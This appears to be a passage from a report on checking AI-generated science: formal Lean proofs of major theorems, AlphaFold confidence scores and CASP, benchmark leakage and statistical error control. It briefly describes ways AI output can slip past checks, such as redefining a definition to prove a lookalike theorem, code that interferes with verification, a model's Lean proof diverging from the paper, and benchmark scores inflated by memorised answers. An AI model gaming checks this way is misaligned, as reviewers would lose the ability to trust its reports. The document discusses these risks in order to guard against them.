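The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by Samuel Ferguson, submitted a proof to a journal, with about 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer code. Twelve referees worked on it for four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

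Hales had meanwhile started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. The team finished in 2014 and found errors in the original proof, all of which they could repair. Hales estimates that the roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years.

AI has since made formal proofs much faster to write. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof assistants. The model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, which would have taken 520 work-years at Flyspeck's pace.

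Line counts exaggerate the gap, since AI models write very long proofs. The company Math, Inc. formalised a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000. AI-written code may also have little use beyond confirming the theorem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a human team that received AI-generated code for the eight-dimensional case, tried to clean it up, and found it easier to start again.

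### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of proof checking so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so it published work on about 9% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

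Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the release within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the release fully solves 63% of the 372 problems and settles special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest need general proofs. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, and a referee's time on one manuscript could easily cost more.

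In August, OpenAI had released a much smaller set, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model formalised all ten arguments in Lean. For the October release, Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure as 300 formalised main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the computer science papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

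Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company took the three down in less than 24 hours. A sign error led to the withdrawals, and none of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

Three of the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal main result were withdrawn, an error rate of 0.7%. That is a minimum, because it includes only errors somebody has found, and most of the papers had hardly any readers. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, told The Verge that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. Avigad and colleagues call most of the manuscripts "impenetrable". Buzzard said the options are to read work that may be wrong, wait for others to read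 it, or wait for a formal proof.

The manuscripts with Lean code needed checking too. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), Buzzard counts 290 results with such code and finds that in about 38 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. If each of the 290 results belongs to one manuscript, about 250 manuscripts, or 35% of the total, have a formal version of their main claim.

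OpenAI had never said otherwise about those 38, but a reader who sees "includes Lean code" could easily assume more. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically across the release.

Mathematicians checked the most important results first. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger and says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The paper's formal statement of its result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI soon repeated the Lean check. Six weeks later, a proof of the full hypothesis implied the same result by a different argument. Other papers are harder to settle individually because they rely on results elsewhere in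 the release that nobody has confirmed.

TechSpot reports that some mathematicians object to assessing work from a model they can't use. Readers don't need the model to check a result with a complete formal proof, since anyone can run the proof through a checker. Access would matter for the 58% of results without such a proof, because knowing how often the model fails would help readers decide how much to trust a manuscript.

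### How people checked the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, a referee working full time would need about twelve years to read that much.

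People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Yet the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in this one the day after its release. They used four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives the answers.

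| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

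The third question guards against a hidden change of definition. A library of 17 million lines could redefine "zeta function" deep inside and then prove an easy theorem that looks like the right one. The separate file contains the statement without a proof and can't use anything in Alpöge's code, so the comparison programs would detect a changed definition.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks hour by hour. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64.

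Sutherland also recorded two problems. A checker called lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, then passed them when he raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict on the proof because it didn't support one of the constructions in it. Neither problem is evidence of an error, since no checker rejected anything.

Running the checkers on an exported file is also safer, because the file is only data. Lean is a programming language, and compiling someone's code can run whatever instructions it contains, including ones that interfere with the check or delete files. The exported file also lets a sceptic whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory repeat the decisive check in minutes, so Anthropic's interest in the result hardly matters.

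### What a reader still has to check

The first question has no automatic answer, because the kernel only ever sees the formal statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis says that for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells the history of the condition *s* ≠ 1 from Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In mathematics ζ(1) has no value, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the formal ζ gets an arbitrary one at 1. David Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and that alone would have made the formal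 hypothesis false. The value is actually about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

Buzzard gives a simpler example of a false statement. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem by saying that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove the statement even though it compiles.

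A completed proof therefore rules out every misstatement that makes the theorem false. It does nothing to rule out a statement that is true and too weak. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an attempt to formalise it, with a short proof:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (_ : 2 < n) (_ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0 := by
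  obtain ⟨p, hp, prime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
  exact ⟨p, 2, prime, Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The statement claims that there are primes *p* and *q* with *n* − *p* − *q* = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, that is the same as *n* = *p* + *q*. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. For *n* = 100, the proof can take *p* = 101 and *q* = 2. Then 100 − 101 is 0 and 0 − 2 is 0, so the equation holds even though 101 + 2 is 103. The same method works for every *n*, because there is always a prime at least as large as *n*. The proof therefore establishes only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Writing *p* + *q* = *n* in the statement would fix the problem.

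Someone reading a proved statement should therefore look mainly for conditions that exclude too much and conclusions that are too weak. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is sound by that standard, because it excludes only the negative even numbers, which are zeros the hypothesis doesn't cover, and the number 1, which isn't a zero.

The reader must also trust the definitions, and proofs can help with that. Loeffler and Stoll describe ζ as the only holomorphic function (smooth in a strict complex sense) that agrees with the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of *s* exceeds 1. Once Lean has checked that Mathlib's ζ has those properties, a reader can rely on them and skip the details of its construction. Artificial Wasteland does something similar for the other statements in Alpöge's release, removing one condition at a time and proving in Lean what then goes wrong.

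Formal statements in newer subjects are harder to read. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. An AI system wrote the definitions that matter in its statement, which take about 5,600 lines, and by November Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but the fake Goldbach theorem would pass the same test.

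### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Mathematicians usually learn from the paper, not the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a formal proof may not confirm the paper it accompanies.

Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave an OpenAI model a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. (At *x* = 0 the factored form gives −1, while the original expression gives 1.) The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, so the theorem is true, but the argument they had submitted is still wrong.

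Nothing in the procedure prevents the Lean proof from departing from the written argument. The model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not check the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can get a proof accepted only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. One lemma concerns a function *F* and the function *N*⁻¹*F* whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. Write ‖*F*‖ₖ for the largest value reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *k*. For some constants *C* and *K* that depend on *m*, the paper and the closest Lean theorem give these bounds:

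$$\text{paper: }\|N^{-1}F\|_m\le C\,\|F\|_{m+4}\qquad\qquad\text{Lean: }\|N^{-1}F\|_m\le K\,\|F\|_{m+5}$$

The Lean version is weaker, since it needs control of one more derivative of *F*. The paper's stronger bound still looks right. If *F* has *m* + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its component at frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Recovering *N*⁻¹*F* multiplies this bound by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by about |*k*|^*m*. That leaves |*k*|⁻³, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. A person has to check this argument, because the Lean code doesn't certify it.

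A second mismatch is larger. In a later step, the paper bounds one effect of pressure by a single quantity, while the Lean code uses a different method to prove a different bound, which involves a second quantity. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's intermediate steps still need ordinary refereeing, even though Lean has confirmed the final theorem. They don't say that the paper is wrong. Avigad and colleagues report that "many of the informal/formal pairs diverge" in the October release as well.

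Readers who only need the theorem can rely on the formal proof, but those who want to use a lemma from the paper elsewhere can do so only if Lean has checked that lemma as written.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, though this result concerns the worst possible texts. On the Navier–Stokes paper, an OpenAI model confirmed each of their two suspected mismatches in a little over three minutes, but the researchers needed slow manual work to be sure. Alpöge's proof has no prose version, so this kind of mismatch cannot arise.

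### What grows with the number of theorems

Checking a formal proof takes almost no human time. The Riemann proof is among the longest ever written, and con-leche checked it in about three and a half hours of total processor time. Large proofs need large machines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. But people can buy more machines and leave them running all night without supervision.

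People's time goes into reading the formal statements. Suppose an expert needs an hour to confirm that a statement matches the claim in its paper, when all the definitions are already in Mathlib. Checking the 372 problems in OpenAI's release would then take about nine weeks of full-time work, and checking 10,000 statements would take five years. Refereeing 10,000 papers at ten hours each would take ten times as long.

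One way to reduce this work is to have the person who knows what a theorem should say read its formal statement. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formalise their own papers. Mathematicians already know which cases they meant to include in their own theorems. For open problems, experts can agree on a formal statement before anyone searches for a proof. Any number of AI systems can then attempt it, and a comparison program can confirm that a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

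New definitions can cancel out the time saved. If a theorem depends on 5,600 unfamiliar lines and an expert can check 200 an hour, checking its statement takes 28 hours, longer than refereeing an ordinary paper in this example. But those lines have to be read only once, however many theorems use them. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, which people have checked carefully. If 10,000 new theorems all used the same 5,600 lines, the 28 hours would add about ten seconds per theorem.

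## Testing the method on answers nobody has seen

Most scientific claims can't be checked by a program like Lean. To find out whether a predicted protein shape is right, somebody usually has to crystallise the protein or freeze it for an electron microscope, which can take years. But people can test the program that makes the predictions instead of checking each prediction. They usually do this with a blind test, in which the program predicts answers that haven't been published yet. The best-known example is a contest called CASP.

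### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and their order largely determines the shape into which the chain folds. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting shapes from sequences, but their methods did poorly in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes were "postdiction", or predicting structures that were already known to the predictors. John Moult and others started CASP in 1994 to rule this out, and it has run every two years since.

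Laboratories that expect to solve a structure soon send CASP's organisers its sequence and keep the structure unpublished. In the 2026 round, according to the timetable from CASP (2026), the organisers released sequences from late April to the end of July and closed modelling a month later. Teams usually get three weeks for each target (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the finished structures. The assessors know the teams only by number and can't compete in the part of the contest they judge.

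The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its true position. If *P*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage of residues within *d* ångströms (Å), then

$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å across. A prediction with 60% of its residues within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 85. Random models score about 20, and predictions that score above 90 are nearly as accurate as experiments.

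### AlphaFold 2 and the rounds since

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 Å in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

The result was so good that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked that the anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, offered a harder test using a receptor from a microbe. They had X-ray data for the receptor but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. Nobody knew the answer, so it could not have been leaked. AlphaFold 2's model was accurate enough to supply the missing information, and the team solved the structure. The other groups' models had roughly the right shape but too many local errors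 to be much use.

CASP's 2024 round is the latest with a full published assessment. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report that 110 groups took part and the assessors used 101 targets. Scores for single proteins hardly rose, probably because most predictions already match experiments to within experimental uncertainty. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, for every protein, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly.

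Other molecules were much harder. RNA predictions were poor unless someone had already solved a related structure. For small molecules bound to proteins, which matter for drug design, AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists need about 1 Å, so roughly half of those predictions were good enough. Even that result came mostly from well-studied drug targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell dramatically on novel combinations.

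The 2026 round therefore concentrated on difficult cases, such as antibodies attached to their targets. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The news came from the team's own computing centre and included no accuracy scores. A first place shows that a method beat its rivals, but all of them may still have been wrong about most of the structures.

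### A confidence score for each residue

CASP measures average accuracy, but a biologist wants to know how accurate the prediction is for one particular protein. AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy at every residue with a score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100. pLDDT is a prediction of another score, LDDT, which compares distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with the same distances in the real one. AlphaFold was trained to predict this score alongside the structure.

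Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than anything in the training data. The best straight line through the results was

$$\text{actual score}\approx0.997\times\text{pLDDT}-1.17$$

A pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an actual score of about 88.6 on average. Individual chains vary a good deal around that average (the correlation between predicted and actual scores is 0.76), but the predicted scores have little overall bias.

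In 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reported that only 35% of human proteins matched any experimental structure, and often only in part. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* now list 241,070,489 predicted structures. If a laboratory took three months to solve each one, the whole set would take about 60 million years. Biologists will never check most of them, but the database is still usable because they can use the high-scoring parts and treat the rest with suspicion.

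CASP and similar tests cover only proteins that laboratories manage to solve, and the others may be harder to predict. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes a check that avoids this problem. Researchers used chemicals to link residues that lie close to each other in human cells, then looked at whether the predicted structures put those residues close enough together. For proteins with no experimental structure, the high-confidence predictions agreed with 92% of the links within a chain, about as many as experimental structures do. Kovalevskiy and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, but others did the experiment. The check is coarse because a prediction can agree with every link and still have many atoms slightly out of place.

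### How often high-confidence predictions are wrong

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) made a finer comparison in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. An X-ray experiment gives a density map, which shows where the electrons are, and a crystallographer fits a model of the atoms into it. The team compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 such maps, which they calculated without using the published models. They did start from AlphaFold predictions when calculating the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

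The published models still matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the difference came from slight bending across the whole protein, and correcting for it raised the predictions' average to 0.67.

They also measured how far each residue was from its place in the published model.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
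|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row is the control. It compares pairs of experimental structures in which the same molecules had packed into different crystals, which gives a rough idea of how much a protein's shape varies anyway. In these pairs, 5% of residues differ by more than 2 Å. Some of the 10% in the top row may therefore reflect real flexibility, but differences this large are still about twice as common between AlphaFold's best predictions and experiment as between two experiments.

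Side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the backbone, matter most in drug design. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, about 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the published model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the experimental data. AlphaFold was no more reliable for the residues biologists cared about enough to discuss by name in the original papers, where the conflict rate was also 7%.

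An error of 1 Å makes little difference when someone compares distantly related proteins, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it could easily mislead someone trying to fit a drug molecule into a protein's binding pocket.

### Disorder, mutations and complexes

Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually gives these regions low confidence scores, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that such scores have become one of the best available predictors of disorder. But in 2023 Reid Alderson and colleagues found that AlphaFold predicts shapes with high confidence for nearly 15% of human disordered regions. Many of these regions seem to fold only when they bind to a partner. The predicted shape may therefore be correct only when the protein is bound, and the confidence score doesn't indicate when this is the case.

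Marina Pak and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in AlphaFold's scores correlated only weakly with how much single mutations destabilise a protein. A mutation that ruins a protein may hardly change the prediction, so AlphaFold's good record on normal proteins is little help to a doctor trying to interpret a patient's mutation.

*Fold or flop* points out that a high pLDDT also concerns only local accuracy. AlphaFold can predict both halves of a protein correctly but get the angle between them wrong, or predict two proteins correctly but join them in the wrong place. It has other scores for judging these arrangements. In one study that Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe, predicted complexes with an interface score above 0.85 rarely conflicted with chemical links measured in bacterial cells, while those scoring between 0.55 and 0.85 varied widely.

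Predictions of protein complexes remain less reliable than those of single proteins. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the 2024 targets were very difficult, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. The people who run the AlphaFold Database have therefore been selective about which complexes they add. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues studied more than 31 million predicted complexes and added 1.8 million high-confidence ones, or about 6%.

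### Functions and links that nobody has confirmed yet

CASP has an unusually good answer key, because a finished structure shows the position of nearly every atom. CAFA, a contest that began in 2010 and asks teams to predict what proteins do, has a worse one. The organisers release a large set of proteins, collect predictions by a deadline, and then wait several months while biologists publish experiments on some of the proteins. In the first round, as Predrag Radivojac and colleagues reported in 2013, the organisers released about 48,000 proteins and could score predictions for 866.

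A predicted function that no experiment has confirmed counts as an error, even though it may be true. Suppose a program predicts 100 functions and 60 are correct, but biologists have so far confirmed only 30. Its measured precision is 30%, although its real precision is 60%. Christophe Dessimoz and colleagues raised this objection in 2013. The scoring can also distort comparisons between programs, because biologists tend to study functions that people already suspect, so surprising predictions take longer to confirm.

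The third round partly solved this by commissioning experiments. Naihui Zhou and colleagues reported in 2019 that laboratories had disabled genes one by one across much of the genomes of a yeast and a bacterium, and recorded which ones the cells needed to form a biofilm, a sticky layer of cells. Such a screen shows which genes a function doesn't need as well as which it does, so there is experimental evidence for marking a prediction wrong. But each screen tests only one function.

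Researchers can run a similar test on programs that find hypotheses in the literature, as Swanson did with fish oil. They choose a cut-off date, give the program only articles published before it, and see whether its proposals appear in later articles. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in 2019 with a program that learned associations between words from millions of materials science abstracts. They trained versions of it on abstracts up to different years and used each version to pick materials that might turn heat into electricity. The program's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to be studied for that property within five years.

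This result shows that the program can predict what scientists will study. It is weaker evidence that the program can predict which materials work, because scientists also study materials that turn out to be useless. A program could do well on this test by learning which topics are fashionable, and the test would count a true hypothesis as a failure if nobody had thought to study it.

### When the model has already read the answers

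A cut-off date is easy to enforce when a program learns only from the articles its users supply, but a large language model has already trained on much of the internet. Telling it to ignore everything after 2020 doesn't remove what it learned from later papers, so it may appear to predict a discovery that was described in its training data.

Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the test answers and gets a share *a* of the others right by reasoning. Its score will be

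$$\text{measured accuracy}=m+(1-m)\,a$$

If *m* is 40% and *a* is 50%, the model scores 70%. On new questions, where memory doesn't help, it would score 50%. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually don't know *m* and can't correct for this.

Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam tried to measure the effect in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). SWE-bench Verified is a popular test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The team gave models only the text of each bug report, without the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The models named the right file in up to 76% of the test's own cases, but in at most 53% of cases from software outside the test. The gap suggests that the models were partly relying on memory. Some of the gap may come from general familiarity with famous software rather than from having seen the particular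 answers, but either would make the test a poor guide to how the models handle unfamiliar code.

Tests of scientific prediction also stop being blind once models have trained on the answers. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues showed models pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with its result altered, and asked which was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, and human experts 63%. The team looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. However, the abstracts date from 2023, so a model trained in 2026 has probably read them.

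Part of an answer can also leak. José Penadés's result on superbugs was unpublished when Co-Scientist proposed it, but New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had access to an earlier paper by his team that contained an important part of the answer. Combining that paper with other work is still useful, though less impressive than starting from nothing.

Agents can also get answers by searching during a test. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, asked general-purpose coding agents to predict protein structures and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the agents couldn't use sequence and structure databases. Looking up a related protein is reasonable in everyday work, but in a test the database must not contain the target itself, and the results apply only to people who will give their agents the same access.

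The safest remedy is to collect the predictions before anyone has the answers, as CASP does. This is slow because the organisers have to wait for laboratories to finish.

### What 90% confidence means

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For every level of confidence *c*,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

If a calibrated system makes 1,000 claims, each with 90% confidence, about 100 should be wrong. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between about 80 and 120. As with any per-method check, this doesn't show which claims are wrong.

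Errors are often not independent. Suppose the 1,000 claims fall into 20 families of 50, and the claims in each family are either all right or all wrong, depending on one shared assumption. The expected number of errors is still 100, but there is a 12% chance of no errors and a 13% chance of 200 or more, so a plan based on about 100 errors could be far off.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. A system that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide what to check first. AlphaFold's scores are useful because they vary and the predictions with low scores contain more errors. Zheng found that the coding agents couldn't reliably tell their better attempts from their worse ones, since they picked the best barely more often than chance.

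A pLDDT of 90 is a prediction that the local geometry will score 90 out of 100, which is easy to mistake for a 90% chance that the residue is right. In Terwilliger and colleagues' data, 90% of residues with scores above 90 were within 2 Å of the published model, but the share would be lower with a limit of 1 Å.

People can turn such scores into probabilities by comparing them with known results. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, did this for interfaces, the places where two proteins meet. They used isotonic calibration, which fits the observed success rates with a curve that never falls as the score rises. If 70% of interfaces with a certain score turn out to be good enough, a new interface with that score gets a probability of 70%. A user who needs 95% can then set the score threshold to match.

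### Where a track record stops applying

An average error rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90 and 2% were below 70. In AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, only 36% are above 90 and 42% are below 70. Applying the error rates in the table to each mix gives

$$\text{test sample: }13\%\qquad\qquad\text{human proteins: about }42\%$$

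Applying the sample's average to the human proteins would underestimate the errors by a factor of three. The 42% is only a rough illustration, because many of the low-scoring human residues are disordered and have no single correct position. Using a separate rate for each level of confidence fixes the underestimate, but it can't help with mutations, where a prediction may score above 90 and still be useless for the question being asked.

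A record on blind tests also covers only the system that was tested. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an atlas of predicted structures far larger than AlphaFold's, made with a different program, ESMFold2. Users of this atlas need blind tests of ESMFold2, because AlphaFold's error rates may not apply to it.

Even without any leak, a test can become less reliable when developers use it repeatedly. If they try 20 versions of a system on the same 500 cases, and every version is really 90% accurate, the best will score about 92.5% by luck. Developers who keep that version and report its score will overstate its accuracy. CASP avoids this by using new proteins in each round, which required help from 56 experimental groups in 2024. That is a lot of work for one contest, but it doesn't grow with the number of predictions people later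 make.

Selecting claims for their high scores can break the link between score and accuracy. In 2022 Basile Wicky and colleagues designed new proteins by changing random sequences until AlphaFold gave them high confidence scores. When the team made some of these proteins in bacteria, few dissolved properly, and the team suspected that the search had found sequences that AlphaFold scored too highly. Another program then rewrote the sequences to suit the same shapes, and many more of the proteins worked. AlphaFold's scores had been reliable for natural proteins, which had not been selected for high scores.

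The database can also go out of date while the program stays the same. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human entries, or 3%, conflicted with newer records of the proteins' sequences. AlphaFold may have predicted those shapes correctly for the sequences it received. EMBL-EBI has since updated the database to match the June 2025 sequence records, removing 39 million entries and adding 66 million.

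## Statistical control of error across thousands of claims

Most machine-made claims have no answer key like CASP's. Often the only evidence for a claim is a pattern that looks too strong to be luck, but a system that tests thousands of claims will find some strong patterns by luck alone. Statistical methods can limit how many of these chance patterns are accepted as claims, with little extra human work as the number of claims grows.

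### Correcting Adam's 20 tests

A P value measures how often luck alone would produce a result at least as strong. If a scientist accepts every hypothesis with P below 5%, a single false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. With 20 false hypotheses, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes (if the tests are independent). With 10,000, about 500 will pass.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk at or below α across *m* tests by accepting a claim only if its P value is at most α/*m*. Each false claim then has at most an α/*m* chance of passing, and there are at most *m* false claims, so the chance that any of them passes is at most α. This is very strict for long lists. With 10,000 tests and α = 5%, a claim needs a P value of 0.000005 or less, and many true claims will fail.

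Scientists who plan to test the surviving claims again can usually tolerate a few false ones. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$P_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the claims ranked 1 to *k*. If all *m* claims were false, about *mP*₍ₖ₎ of them would have P values that small by luck. Dividing by *k* gives a cautious estimate of the share of accepted claims that are false, and the rule keeps that estimate at or below α.

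Adam's 20 hypotheses about yeast genes show how the two procedures differ. The 12 strongest all have P values of 0.0003 or less and pass both at the 5% level. The table lists the other eight.

| Rank | Gene | P value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | YJL218W | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0325 | Both |
| 14 | XYL2 | 0.0052 | 0.0025 | 0.0350 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
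| 15 | BNA3 | 0.0084 | 0.0025 | 0.0375 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 16 | YNR027W | 0.0259 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 17 | FMS1 | 0.0289 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 18 | YER152C | 0.0332 | 0.0025 | 0.0450 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 19 | YJL045W | 0.1300 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | Neither |
| 20 | MEU1 | 0.1421 | 0.0025 | 0.0500 | Neither |

Bonferroni correction keeps 13 hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all 18 that passed without correction, because so many of Adam's P values are tiny. The five hypotheses that only Bonferroni rejects include those about BNA3 and YER152C, two of the three genes whose proteins were active in the team's direct assay, and the one about FMS1, which the literature supports. So of the five hypotheses Bonferroni removed, probably more were true than false.

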